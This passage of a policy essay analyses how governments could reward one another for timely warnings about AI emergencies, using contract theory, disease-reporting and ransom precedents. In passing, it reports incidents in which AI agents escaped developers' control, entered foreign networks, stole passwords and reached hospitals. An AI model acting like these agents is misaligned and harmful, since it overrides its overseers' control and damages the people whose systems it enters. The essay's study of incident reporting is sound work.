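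Incidents that outsiders do not know about are a better test of Dye's model. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper's account of an NBC News report, describes a lawsuit by the state of California. The suit alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but had made only 27 public. If this is true, most of the incidents stayed private while outsiders had no reason to ask about them. Some may have been too minor to publish, and the number comes from OpenAI's opponent in court.

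A duty to keep and report records would narrow this gap only if it covered models that companies never release. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules might not cover the internal model that OpenAI held mainly responsible for the breach.

Other organisations received alerts with much less publicity. By early October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 outside organisations of unusual activity by its agents, according to *אחרי פרשות סוכני ה-AI*, a report by the Israeli news site ynet. The company stressed that a notice did not necessarily mean a breach. An organisation that receives a notice but keeps poor logs would depend on OpenAI to find out what happened.

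### Indonesia's virus samples

Indonesia is the closest example of a state that reported an outbreak but held back material others needed. From early 2007 it refused to send samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the World Health Organization's laboratories, complaining that foreign companies used them to make vaccines that Indonesia could not afford. Laxminarayan and colleagues cite it as a country that demanded access to vaccines in return. It kept reporting cases, and the WHO's table of confirmed human infections lists Indonesian cases for 2007, 2008 and 2009. But in June 2008 the health minister said that her ministry would no longer announce each death as it happened, so the public alerts became slower too. Scientists need samples, not just case counts, to track how a virus changes and to develop vaccines. Indonesia's bargaining is easy to recognise because it openly stated what it wanted,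 whereas a state that withheld logs could say it was protecting secrets.

### Telling secrecy from bargaining

A state that demands payment may be covering a real loss rather than exploiting the emergency. In the example, providing the detail costs the state 15, so a price of 15 would only compensate it. The other 12.5 is its bargaining gain, but receiving states cannot separate the two amounts because only the reporting state knows what its secrets are worth.

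A better test is to offer the state a way to share the information without giving up the secret. Receiving states could ask for the list of stolen passwords without the rest of the logs, or for a visit by inspectors who take no copies. A state worried about secrecy has good reason to accept, while one that wants payment would rather refuse, because sharing the information in any form leaves it with less to sell. The test can still fail if the state distrusts the inspectors, or if even a short visit would reveal too much.

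The reason a government gives for withholding a file should also fit that file. Privacy justifies removing patients' names from a log, but not withholding a list of the computers that agents reached. Security justifies keeping quiet about a flaw in widely used software, but only until the maker has repaired it. Trade secrecy can remain a valid reason for longer, and it applies more to transcripts and weights than to logs. If a government changes its reason within days, or shares a file with an ally while calling it too dangerous to share with others, it is probably bargaining.

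By these standards, OpenAI looked more like a company protecting its secrets than one bargaining. It let outsiders read complete transcripts in its offices but restricted what they could publish. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed no more than 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property. Wijk and colleagues stated that, apart from omissions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, but readers cannot check this.

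Unclear rules about secrets can also make engineers afraid to share the files they hold. In autumn 2026 OpenAI parted with three safety researchers who, it said, had mishandled sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. One had been the company's technical contact for METR and Redwood. He wrote that the company had cited his communication with METR, which he regarded as part of his job, according to The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*. OpenAI disputes the researchers' account and has not said what information was involved. Whoever is right, an engineer at another company might now hesitate to send logs abroad during an emergency unless a written rule listed the files they could send.

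### Releasing the detail in stages

OpenAI published its account in stages, with a preliminary statement on 21 July, updates on 28 and 29 July, a conference talk on 5 August and the technical report three weeks later. METR has proposed something similar for serious incidents in general. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

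Two governments could agree to share information in stages, starting with the most urgent and least secret files. The reporting state might owe an alert within hours, a list of stolen passwords and affected computers within a day, and fuller logs within a week. Suppose the detail and help are worth 40 in total, and the list accounts for 25 of that. If five days of bargaining delay everything after the alert, the receiving states lose 20. If the list arrives on day 0 and bargaining delays only the rest, they lose 7.5.

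But each stage gives the state another chance to stop and ask for more. Setting dates in advance would make a missed stage obvious, though it would not force the state to continue. The agreement should also protect a state from blame when it corrects an earlier stage, just as it should excuse an honest false alarm. The first explanation of the July attack, for example, was misleading even though OpenAI knew far more than anyone else.

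### Inspection where the files are kept

Inspectors who visit a laboratory can study files that its government would never send abroad. The METR and Redwood visits show that this is possible but slow. The two organisations reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, nine days after the company identified its agents, and published four weeks later. That would have been far too late for a hospital under attack. Inspection is better suited to working out why an emergency happened, whether it is over and whether the first account was complete.

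METR also got less access from OpenAI than it says investigators need. It wants outsiders to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. In the July investigation it had the interviews and most of the transcripts, but it could not run the main model, and the agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. Letting inspectors run a model on the laboratory's own computers would show them how it behaves without giving them the weights. Even this would be hard to arrange between the United States and China, given Chatham House's judgment that Beijing cannot accept such access.

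Inspectors who depend on an invitation may also soften their findings. Wijk and colleagues took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. They admit knowing that their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the discussion site LessWrong blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". The NTSB, the American agency that investigates plane crashes, does not need an airline's permission to begin. No agency has comparable powers over a foreign government's laboratories, so inspection between states would have to rest on a treaty signed before the emergency.

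### Leaving the files with a neutral body

A reporting state could also give a sealed copy of its files to a neutral body, which would release them under conditions agreed in advance. The state could no longer hold out for a larger reward, and the receiving states would know that the files existed, which removes the uncertainty in Dye's model. But the state would still choose what to deposit, and it could delay the deposit just as it could delay sending the files. Companies could avoid these problems by depositing their logs every day, before anyone knew of an emergency, though the body would then hold large amounts of secret material about events that never mattered.

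Protecting that material would be difficult. METR (2026) describes security rules that classify hidden reasoning and test results from private models as sensitive, and put details of training, release dates and internal incidents in an even stricter category. METR walls off both categories from its other work. A body that served rival governments would hold secrets from both sides, which would make it an obvious target for spies. Paul Triolo told VOA that a US-Chinese incident channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. The body would also need a great deal of computing power, since many transcripts from the July incident were millions of tokens long. Weights would be the most dangerous thing to deposit. It would be safer to leave them encrypted at the laboratory and give the neutral body only the key.

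A state that does not trust any outside body could instead send a digital fingerprint of the logs with its alert and keep the logs. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file. It reveals nothing about the contents, but any change to the file produces a different code. If the state later released the logs, the receiving states could check that nobody had changed them during the bargaining. They would still not know whether the logs were complete, or whether the agents had altered them before the state took the fingerprint.

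## Rewards committed before any emergency

Sealed files and inspections help receiving states check a warning, but they do not set its price. Governments could agree on the price before any emergency, when nobody yet has a warning to withhold. In the worked example, that price would have to be at least 70 to cover the cost of detection, while bargaining after the danger appears yields only 60.

### An option to sell at a fixed price

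An option contract gives one party the right, but not the duty, to trade on set terms. Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995), in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation*, showed that a simple option contract can solve the hold-up problem. The seller decides whether to deliver, and the contract fixes one payment for delivery and another for non-delivery. Their result requires that a court can verify whether the seller delivered.

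Suppose five receiving states sign a treaty that promises 75 for a warning on day 0 and nothing if no warning comes. When an emergency occurs, the reporting state has already spent 50 on detection and spends another 20 on giving the warning, so it ends up 5 ahead. The receiving states save 100 and end up 25 ahead, with each paying 15 and saving 20. Because the treaty fixes these shares, no state can withhold its share in the hope that another will pay.

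After detecting the emergency, the reporting state might still ask for 90. But it gains 55 by warning at the agreed price and nothing by staying silent, so the receiving states can ignore the demand. They cannot push the price down to 40 either, because the state can send the warning and claim its 75. *The Hold-Up Problem and Incomplete Contracts* (Schmitz, 2001), a nontechnical survey, explains the effect by what each side would get if talks failed. A seller without a contract would get nothing, but a seller with one could still sell at the agreed price, and would gain more from doing so if it had invested in lowering its costs.

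If the emergency involved an unusually valuable secret, giving the warning might cost the reporting state 85, and it would refuse to do so for 75. The warning would still be worth 100 to the buyers, so the two sides would negotiate a new price. Nöldeke and Schmidt assume that the buyer has all the bargaining power at this point and needs to pay only 85. That assumption fits an emergency poorly, because buyers whose hospitals are under attack are in a weak bargaining position. If the two sides instead split the remaining gain of 15 equally, the price would be 92.5.

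A price that is too high also rewards warnings that are not worth sending. Suppose agents do something trivial abroad, and a warning would save the receiving states only 15. At a price of 75, the state would send the warning anyway and gain 55, while the receiving states would lose 60. They would lose slightly less by paying the state 55 not to send it. Schmitz notes that when some trades are not worth making, the price must be lower, or the seller will invest too much. Here the state would hire staff to search for trivial incidents. A treaty could avoid this by paying only for incidents above some threshold, provided an outsider can check whether an incident meets it.

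The price should also fall as time passes, since a state that gets 75 whenever it reports has no reason to hurry. If the price fell by 10 a day, the receiving states would keep 25 whenever the warning came, and the reporting state would bear the whole loss from delay.

| Day of warning | Value to receiving states | Price | Gain of reporting state after the cost of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 75 | 55 |
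| 1 | 90 | 65 | 45 |
| 3 | 70 | 45 | 25 |
| 5 | 50 | 25 | 5 |
| 6 | 40 | 15 | −5 |

On day 6 the warning is still worth twice what it costs to give, but the state would rather not give it. A minimum price of 25 would fix this. The treaty would also have to define day 0. The day the agents first entered a foreign network would work better than the day the state first knew, because the victims' logs may show it and the state would have a reason to detect escapes sooner.

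No court can force a government to pay a promised reward, so receiving states could make their promise more believable by depositing the money with an international fund when they sign.

### Paying for a better warning

The option contract rewards a state for delivering a warning, but does much less to reward it for delivering a good one. In *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, Hausch and Che (1999) studied "cooperative" investments, which directly benefit the investor's partner, such as a seller's spending on quality. "Selfish" investments, such as a machine that lowers the seller's own costs, benefit the investor instead. Hausch and Che find that if the parties cannot commit not to renegotiate, a contract for cooperative investments is no better than signing nothing and bargaining afterwards.

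Suppose a basic warning is worth 60 to the receiving states, and a warning backed by detailed records of what the agents did is worth 100. Keeping the records costs 15, and giving either warning costs 20. Without a contract, an equal split of the surplus gives the reporting state a gain of 20 from a basic warning and 40 from a detailed one. The state keeps records because they add 20 to its gain and cost only 15. Now suppose a treaty fixes the price of any warning at 50. The state gains 30 whether or not it has records, so it stops keeping them and can give only basic warnings.

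The receiving states could try to encourage detailed warnings by promising 95 and reserving the right to refuse. They would refuse a basic warning worth 60 and accept a detailed one worth 100, so the reporting state would have good reason to keep records. But when the detailed warning came, the receiving states could refuse it too and then offer to negotiate. The reporting state would lose more by walking away than by agreeing, so an equal split would bring the price back to 60. The receiving states would then gain 40, compared with 5 if they paid the 95. The promise therefore has no effect unless a refusal is final, and no government could leave its hospitals without help to keep such a rule.

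Schmitz describes more elaborate contracts that have the same weakness. In one, buyer and seller each tell a court what the goods are worth. If the figures match, they trade at that price; otherwise there is no trade or payment. Each side has a reason to tell the truth if it expects the other to. Two governments using this scheme would have to leave a warning unsent if their estimates of its value differed.

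The result depends on how the parties would bargain. Schmitz reports that contracts can still produce efficient cooperative investments if only one side invests and renegotiation gives one side the whole gain. Vercammen's *Cooperative Investment and the Value of Contracting with Transaction Costs* also finds contracts generally valuable in Hausch and Che's setting, under a different assumption about what buyer and seller know.

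People may also behave differently from the theory. *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment with 960 participants in which investments benefited only the other party and nobody could rule out renegotiation. In theory, option contracts should have been useless under these conditions, but they significantly improved the incentive to invest compared with having no contract. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that people may treat the agreed terms as a reference point for what is fair. Governments might do the same, since a minister who demands 90 after signing for 75 has to explain the difference in public. However, the participants were not responsible for a country under attack, and a large enough emergency might make an old price seem irrelevant.

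### Whether detection benefits mainly the other side

When an emergency does its damage abroad, most of the benefit of detecting it goes to other countries, so spending on detection looks like a cooperative investment. If it is, Hausch and Che's result suggests that a reward fixed in advance would add nothing.

But a state that has detected no emergency has no genuine warning to deliver. If the receiving states can tell which warnings are genuine and pay only for those, detection makes delivery possible, at a cost of 20. Detection resembles what the theory calls a selfish investment, because it lowers the seller's cost of delivery. The option contract rewards it fully, since the state could never claim the 75 without spending 50 on detection.

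The classification therefore depends on what an outsider can verify. If a hospital is told that agents are using a particular password, it can confirm this within minutes. A vague message that "some systems may be at risk" is harder to judge, and a state could send it without having detected anything. If the treaty paid for such a message, spending on detection would improve only its quality, and the state would have no reason to spend more than it takes to write one.

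Spending on record-keeping, on staff who can answer foreign engineers' questions, and on searches for missing copies of a model is more clearly cooperative. The state could give a warning without this spending, but the spending improves the warning by an amount that an arbitrator could hardly measure. Governments can make part of it verifiable by naming particular files that a state must hand over, as in the staged plan that requires a list of stolen passwords within a day. They could then pay separately for the list. For the rest, a duty to keep logs, with inspections in ordinary times, would probably do more than payment.

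### A model of looking for outbreaks and reporting them

In Laxminarayan and Malani's model, a country first chooses how much to spend on surveillance. An outbreak then occurs with probability p₀, and surveillance detects it with a probability q that rises with spending, though each extra dollar raises q by less. If the country reports, the WHO sends medical help worth c, and other countries impose sanctions that cost the country S. The outbreak then grows into an epidemic with probability p, which falls as the country receives more help. An epidemic costs the country E.

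A country that has detected an outbreak can use its own medical resources m against it in secret. It reports only if

S ≤ [p(m) − p(m + c)] × E,

which means that the foreign help must prevent more expected harm than the sanctions cause.

Suppose an epidemic would cost 200. Its probability is 50 percent if nobody detects the outbreak, 30 percent if the country fights it in secret, and 15 percent if foreign help arrives. Compared with fighting in secret, foreign help prevents an expected loss of 30, so the country reports the outbreak if sanctions are 20 and hides it if they are 50.

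The same quantities determine how hard the country looks. An undetected outbreak has an expected cost of 100. With sanctions of 20, a detected and reported one costs 30 plus 20, so detecting an outbreak is worth 50. Laxminarayan and Malani show that a country that plans to report goes on spending until the last dollar raises q by

1 / (p₀ × {[p(0) − p(m + c)] × E − S}).

When detection is worth more to the country, this number is smaller and the country spends more on surveillance. Better medical help therefore increases both reporting and surveillance. In the example with sanctions of 50, help that cut the probability of an epidemic to 2 percent would lower the cost of a reported outbreak to 54, below the 60 that a hidden one costs. The country would start to report, and the value of detection would rise from 40 to 46.

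Paying for surveillance works less well. If the WHO gives money with no conditions, the country cuts its own spending by the same amount, unless the subsidy is larger than everything it used to spend. The WHO could instead pay on the condition that WHO doctors see the results, which amounts to a promise to report. This condition changes nothing for a country that would have reported anyway. For the country facing sanctions of 50, detection was worth 40 when it could hide the outbreak. Once it has to publish, a detected outbreak means a loss of 80, so detection is worth only 20. The country then cuts its own surveillance so much that the total falls even with the WHO's money included, again unless the subsidy exceeds what the country used to spend.

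Less surveillance still leads to more public reports, because the earlier findings stayed secret. Whether epidemics become more or less likely depends on whether the earlier help outweighs the missed outbreaks. The same could happen with an AI treaty that gave members computing power for monitoring in return for automatic access to the results. A government afraid of what the monitors might find could accept the computers and assign few people to them.

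Other countries can also penalize a member by withdrawing its benefits. Laxminarayan and Malani consider giving countries development aid in advance and ending it if a country turns out to have an epidemic it never reported. They conclude that this is expensive, because the WHO must pay every country even in years without an epidemic, and that it would be hard to cut off a country in the middle of one. Cutting off a country would be easier under an AI treaty if the emergency had done damage only abroad.

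In their 2007 version, Laxminarayan and Malani add that the WHO cannot use medical help as leverage, because it wants to stop the disease and so cannot credibly threaten to withhold help from a country that has reported. The same motive makes help a credible reward, since the donor will want to send it when the time comes. Engineers who help a reporting state shut down escaped agents would also be a credible reward, because the states that receive the warning want the agents gone too. Cash is not a reward of this kind, because those states gain nothing further from paying once the warning has arrived.

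### Vaccines for countries that reported meningitis

Laxminarayan and colleagues studied the best real example of a fixed rule that gives countries a benefit when they report an outbreak. After a large outbreak of bacterial meningitis in sub-Saharan Africa in 1996, the WHO set up an international group to supply subsidised vaccines. A country qualified by showing that weekly cases in the affected districts had passed a set threshold. By the time of the study, the group had handled close to 30 million doses.

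The study used annual case reports from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002, with the main estimates covering 1980 to 2002. It compared three periods: the years before Saudi Arabia's 1988 vaccination rule for pilgrims, the years under that rule alone, and the years from 1997, when the vaccine supply was also in place. It left out 1988 and 1996 because the rules changed during those years. It recorded only whether each country reported any cases in a given year, then measured the change from one year to the next. The regression allowed each country its own average change, so that lasting differences between countries would not distort the result. Measles, to which neither rule applied, served as the control disease.

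| Change in the share of countries reporting, per year | Pilgrim vaccination rule | Vaccine supply |
|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | −5.0 points | +6.2 points |
| Measles | −1.6 points, not significant | −0.4 points, not significant |
| Meningitis relative to measles | −3.4 points | +6.6 points |

The estimates are trends relative to the years before 1988. With vaccines available, about three more countries out of 54 began reporting each year. Unlike the pilgrim rule estimate, the vaccine estimate holds up in the comparison with measles and grows slightly. Using cholera as the control gave similar results.

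The pilgrim rule should have mattered most in countries that send pilgrims to Mecca. The estimated fall was 5.4 points in countries where more than 1 percent of the population is Muslim and 2.4 points elsewhere. The second estimate is too uncertain to show a difference because it is based on only six countries.

The vaccine supply arrived together with a new standard method for reporting meningitis, which might have increased reports even without any reward. Laxminarayan and colleagues argue that better methods should have helped most in the meningitis belt, yet reports rose more outside it. They add that vaccines should reduce outbreaks and therefore reports, so the true effect on willingness to report may be larger than they estimate. They caution that a study of this kind cannot prove what caused the rise. The 1996 epidemic may also have made health ministries more alert afterwards.

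The study supports the claim that tying a benefit to reporting brings more reports, but it provides less evidence about hold-up. It counted a country as reporting if the country admitted a single case at any time in a year, so the data cannot show whether a report came in the first week or the tenth. It also included no countries that had to negotiate for their vaccines, so it cannot compare committed rewards with negotiated ones.

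The reward was also unusual in that it was a remedy for the danger the country reported. A health ministry that delayed its report to get more vaccine would have let the disease spread at home. Help with shutting down escaped agents would discourage delay in the same way if the agents were attacking the reporting state's own networks. If they were doing harm only abroad, the government would have little use for the help.

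### One payment for prevention and for reporting

A reward that encourages warnings can also make emergencies less unwelcome. Farm policy has faced this problem for years, because governments pay farmers for animals slaughtered to stop a disease. Gramig, Horan and Wolf (2008), in *Livestock Disease Indemnity Design When Moral Hazard Is Followed by Adverse Selection*, analyse a farmer who alone knows what precautions he takes before an outbreak and whether his herd is infected after one. The payment affects both. They compare the best achievable payments and precautions with those that a fully informed government would choose, to show the trade-off between sharing the farmer's risk and keeping him careful.

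Slides from Michigan State University that draw on this work describe the farmer's alternative to reporting as "shoot, shovel and shut up". A generous payment makes that less attractive, but it also reduces the loss to a farmer who neglected precautions. The slides conclude that one instrument cannot encourage both reporting and precaution, so a second is needed.

Once precautions are added to the worked example, no single price gives a state a reason both to look for emergencies and to prevent them. At a price of 75, a state that already has its detection staff gains 55 from an emergency that does no damage at home. If better isolation of AI tests cost it 5 a year and lowered the yearly chance of an escape from 50 to 30 percent, the state would also lose a fifth of 55, or 11, in expected gains. The precaution would therefore cost it 16 in total. Cutting the price to 20 would remove the loss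 of 11, but then the state would no longer pay for detection.

A membership benefit can be the second instrument. If states whose laboratories passed an inspection each year received 20, the precaution would leave the state 4 better off, and the reward for warnings could stay at 75. The inspectors would have to be able to notice a badly isolated test, and a state that refuses to let foreigners near its models would have to admit the inspectors.

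In the United States, by contrast, the Department of Agriculture made bird flu payments conditional on the precautions a farm had taken before an outbreak (Tonsor and Schulz, 2018). This gives farmers a strong reason to be careful, but a farmer who skipped the precautions and then finds sick birds has less to gain by reporting them. A similar rule for AI would remove the reward from states with careless laboratories, which are the most likely to have an emergency to report. Paying for precautions and warnings separately avoids this problem.

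### Vaccines in exchange for pathogens

Even a well-designed scheme must first be negotiated. The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which member states adopted in May 2025, includes a benefit committed in advance. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens in return for access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Without such terms, countries can withhold samples, as Indonesia did with bird flu.

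Under Article 12 of the agreement, each participating manufacturer would give the WHO rapid access to a targeted 20 percent of its production as it is made during a pandemic emergency, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) from Rebel News, a Canadian outlet critical of the treaty. At least 10 percent of production would be donated, and the WHO would get the rest of its share at affordable prices. The agreement leaves the definition of a participating manufacturer to an unfinished annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS).

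The main text therefore sets the percentage but doesn't specify which companies owe it. The agreement cannot open for signature without the annex. LiFO's *Ο κόσμος «απροετοίμαστος» για την επόμενη πανδημία καθώς οι χώρες δεν συμφωνούν*, a Greek report based on the Guardian's, says 60 countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

Negotiators were supposed to present the annex to the World Health Assembly in May 2026. They missed that date and asked for time until May 2027 or an earlier special session (*WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, a WHO statement reprinted by Africa Global Village). A two-week meeting in July ended without consensus, and another round ended on 13 November without a final text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target, and Rebel News lists three more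 rounds between January and March.

The dispute is about whether anyone will be bound to provide the benefits. According to Hindustan Times' *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing*, developing countries want companies and laboratories that use the pathogens to register and sign enforceable standard contracts with the WHO. They also want production licences and payments linked to revenue. Developed countries have resisted compulsory contracts and pressed for rapid sharing, in some versions with anonymous access to genetic data.

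The argument for binding benefits starts from Article 12, which places access and benefit-sharing on an "equal footing". A country cannot take back a genetic sequence it has uploaded, so without a contract it has no claim on the vaccine and must rely on the other side to keep its promise. Anonymous access makes this worse because, as Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* points out, nobody can ask an unknown user to share anything. A country that expects to get nothing has less reason to share the next sample quickly, so binding terms might speed up access in the long run.

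The opposing argument is that conditions slow science that everybody needs. A researcher who must register and accept obligations before downloading a sequence may start later or choose another project. In a pandemic, a delay of a few days could lead to many deaths, including in the countries that wanted the conditions. LiFO reports that several European countries fear compulsory sharing of products would discourage research and propose a mix of compulsory and voluntary rules.

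The two arguments conflict less than the length of the talks suggests. Registration with standard terms takes little time if the terms already exist, and users could download a sequence at once and owe the benefits later. The larger obstacle is how much companies would owe, because giving up a fifth of production and some revenue is expensive whenever they learn of the duty. The delay that worries the developed countries would mostly come from bargaining over terms during an outbreak, which is still how terms would be set until the annex is finished.

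The talks also show that hold-up can move from the emergency to the drafting of the rules. Governments began negotiating in 2021 and adopted the main agreement in 2025, but it is worth little without the annex. Each group can now withhold its consent to the annex after the others have put years of work into the agreement. Part of this is ordinary bargaining, which can last years even when both sides act in good faith. Visible deaths push governments to settle during an outbreak, but negotiators working before one can't tell how much harm a month of delay will do, because that depends on when the next pandemic begins. According to Rebel News, the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told the delegates that the real deadline was the next pandemic.

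An AI treaty with rewards would face similar disputes over who pays, which companies must supply computing power or model access, and whether a promise binds a later government. It might also lack an important member. The United States says its withdrawal from the WHO took effect in January 2026, which puts it outside the body negotiating the pathogen deal. The United States and China agreed to their own channel within days, but only by leaving out the triggers and duties that usually take longest to negotiate.

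Governments could sign a duty to send alerts that takes effect before they finish an annex on rewards. Receiving states would get warnings sooner, but they would have little reason to finish the annex. Developing countries have the same worry about sharing pathogens before the benefits are binding. A small fixed payment that began with the duty and rose each year until the annex was complete would give receiving states a reason to finish it.

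## Payment settled after the danger is known

Governments that have not finished such an annex can still pay for a warning, but they have to settle the amount after they learn of the danger. Waiting has some advantages, because negotiators who know what a warning is worth can refuse to pay for a trivial one, which a fixed price of 75 would reward like any other. They can also pay 300 for a warning that saves 500, more than any treaty would have promised.

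Payment afterwards also costs nothing in years without an emergency, whereas a treaty that gave ten members a yearly benefit of 20 each would cost 2,000 over a decade without one. Pre-set rewards share this advantage over membership benefits.

Bargaining over the payment takes days while the warning loses value, and an equal split of its value leaves the reporting state too little reason to pay for detection. The negotiators also have to know what the warning is worth, and the reporting state can hardly show them without revealing the warning itself.

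### Arrow's paradox

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that a buyer does not know what information is worth until he has it, and by then "he has in effect acquired it without cost". Economists call this Arrow's paradox. The paradox disappears if the seller keeps a legal right over the use of the information, as an inventor with a patent does. But a government cannot patent the news that AI agents are inside a hospital's network, and no court would stop the hospital from acting on it.

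Arrow suggested that buyers might rely on the average value of similar information in the past. Suppose that half of all warnings are serious, worth 100 each but costing 65 to give because the logs expose how a leading model works. The other half are minor, worth 20 and costing 5. A receiving state that cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, 60. No state will give a serious warning at that price, so the gain of 35 that each would have produced is lost. Only minor warnings are for sale, and once the receiving states notice this, they will pay at most 20.

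The paradox affects alerts more than technical details. A state cannot say what its alert is about without giving the alert. But it can say that it holds the list of passwords that AI agents stole from a certain hospital, and the hospital will have a good idea of what the list is worth without seeing it. A government might therefore give its alert for free, because it cannot sell it, and then bargain hard over the technical details.

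Arrow also pointed out that information should ideally be free to everyone, apart from the cost of passing it on, but that nobody would then have a financial reason to produce it. In an ideal socialist economy, he wrote, the inventor's reward would not depend on what users pay. A membership benefit similarly separates the reward from what users pay.

### Why a state that expects no payment stays silent

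Suppose the receiving states avoid the paradox by promising 60 for a warning and paying after they have read it. Once they have read it, they gain nothing more by paying. Withholding or cutting a promised reward at this point is called reneging.

| What happens on day 0 | Reporting state | Receiving states |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0 | 0 |
| Warning, and the receiving states pay 60 | +40 | +40 |
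| Warning, and the receiving states pay nothing | −20 | +100 |

A reporting state that expects the receiving states to renege expects to lose 20 by giving the warning, so it does not warn them. The receiving states then forgo the 40 they would have gained by keeping their word. The reporting state does not need to be certain of payment, since it gains on average from warning if it thinks the chance of receiving the 60 is more than one in three.

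Detection requires much more trust, because the state has to recover 70 rather than 20. With a pre-set reward of 75, the state would have to be at least 93 percent sure of being paid before it hired anyone to look for emergencies. Pre-set rewards are therefore also vulnerable to reneging, unless the money is already in a fund.

If the receiving states pay first, the temptation to renege shifts to the reporting state. Once it has the 60, it could save its cost of 20 by sending nothing, or it could send a vague message and claim to know no more. The receiving states would struggle to prove otherwise.

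### Repeated dealing, instalments and a third party

Receiving states have less reason to renege if they expect more warnings from the same government. If they renege on a payment of 60 today, they lose a gain of 40 from each later warning it would have sold them. If later gains count as much as present ones, they do better by paying when they expect at least two more warnings, and by reneging when they expect only one. The United States and China might each expect several from the other, but a small state with a single warning to sell has the most reason to fear that the others will not pay.

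Other governments can strengthen this discipline if they learn what happened. A reporting state in Asia may refuse to trust a European government that cheated a neighbour. But warnings between governments are often secret, and a receiving state can always say it withheld the money because the warning was late or incomplete.

Selling the information in pieces reduces the amount at risk. In *Selling Information*, Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016) model a seller who can prove the value of what she knows only by disclosing it, and a buyer who will not pay once he has learned it. They show when her best strategy is to give away part of the information first and sell the rest gradually. Even then, she is paid only part of what the information is worth.

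Suppose the list of stolen passwords has five parts, each worth 20 to the receiving states. The reporting state sends one part free to prove that the list is real, and asks for 12 before it sends each of the others. The receiving states never risk more than 12 at a time. If the reporting state took a payment and sent nothing, it would lose the later payments, which are worth more to it than the small effort of sending a file. This incentive disappears only with the last part, for which the receiving states have to rely on the reporting state's good faith.

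Paying for a warning in instalments protects the seller against a buyer who reneges, but it does so by letting the seller withhold most of the information for as long as possible, which is the behaviour that receiving states fear. If the warning is split into five parts and the fifth lists passwords that AI agents are already using, a hospital cannot wait for five rounds of payment. Instalments suit slower work better, such as several weeks of help with finding out how the escape happened.

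A third party can remove the need for instalments. In an earlier version of the model, Hörner and Skrzypacz found that a mediator lets the seller get the full value of the information. In the worked example, the price would be 100, leaving the reporting state 30 ahead after paying for detection and the warning. That would give it a good reason to look for emergencies, but the receiving states would gain nothing. A treaty could instead direct the mediator to aim for a price between 70 and 100.

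The receiving states would pay the agreed sum to a neutral body, which would release it once the warning proved genuine, so they could no longer save money by breaking their word. The body could also read the warning before they did and tell them whether it was worth buying. For example, it could ask one hospital to test three of the passwords without showing anyone the rest. Governments would have to choose and staff the body before any emergency, as they would for a body that held sealed logs, but they could still leave the price open. They would also have to forbid the receiving states from deciding alone whether a warning was genuine, since those states would have a financial reason to say that it was not.

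### Why receiving states find it hard to refuse

Before the information arrives, the receiving states are in the opposite position and may be unable to refuse to pay. They might announce that they will never pay for a warning, hoping that states will then warn for free. But suppose a reporting state asks for 60 while agents are inside their hospitals. Paying leaves them 40 better off than refusing, and if they refused, ministers would have to explain why to patients' families. A reporting state that expects them to pay will ignore the announcement.

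Refusing can still make sense for a government that considers later emergencies. It loses 40 today, but saves 60 later if its firmness persuades a reporting state that would have warned anyway not to ask for money. Refusing is therefore worthwhile if the government thinks the chance of this is more than two in three. Firmness gains it nothing with a state that would stay silent without a reward, and it would lose 40 again each time it refused such a state.

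Several receiving states would find it even harder to keep refusing to pay. Any one of them could pay quietly and share the warning for free, so the others would have little reason to stop it. The others could then claim that they had never paid for a warning, but the reporting state would learn that refusals do not last.

### What refusing ransoms did for governments

Governments have long faced a similar choice when terrorists take their citizens hostage. Brian Michael Jenkins's RAND paper *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018) traces the American no-concessions policy to March 1973, when terrorists in Khartoum murdered two American diplomats and a Belgian official. The policy is meant to prevent future kidnappings by giving kidnappers nothing to gain, but some current hostages may die as a result.

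Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, tested whether concessions lead to more kidnappings. They compared three groups of countries: the United States and the United Kingdom, which publicly refuse to pay; the rest of the European Union; and ten countries whose governments reportedly pay, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain. They modelled kidnappings as events with an average rate that can change at particular dates, and estimated how much the kidnappers' earlier successes in winning concessions raised that rate.

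They estimated that such successes encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group, and 26 to 57 percent more from 1978 to 2013. According to Jenkins's account of the study, the median rate rose by 80 percent for the European Union after 2006 and by 72 percent for the ten paying countries after 2008. The 87 percent increase that the refusing countries avoided is the model's estimate of what would have happened otherwise, not an observed fall.

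Jenkins also gives the share of cases in which the kidnappers obtained a concession:

| Nationality of the hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Rest of the European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten paying countries | 20.2% | 23.8% |

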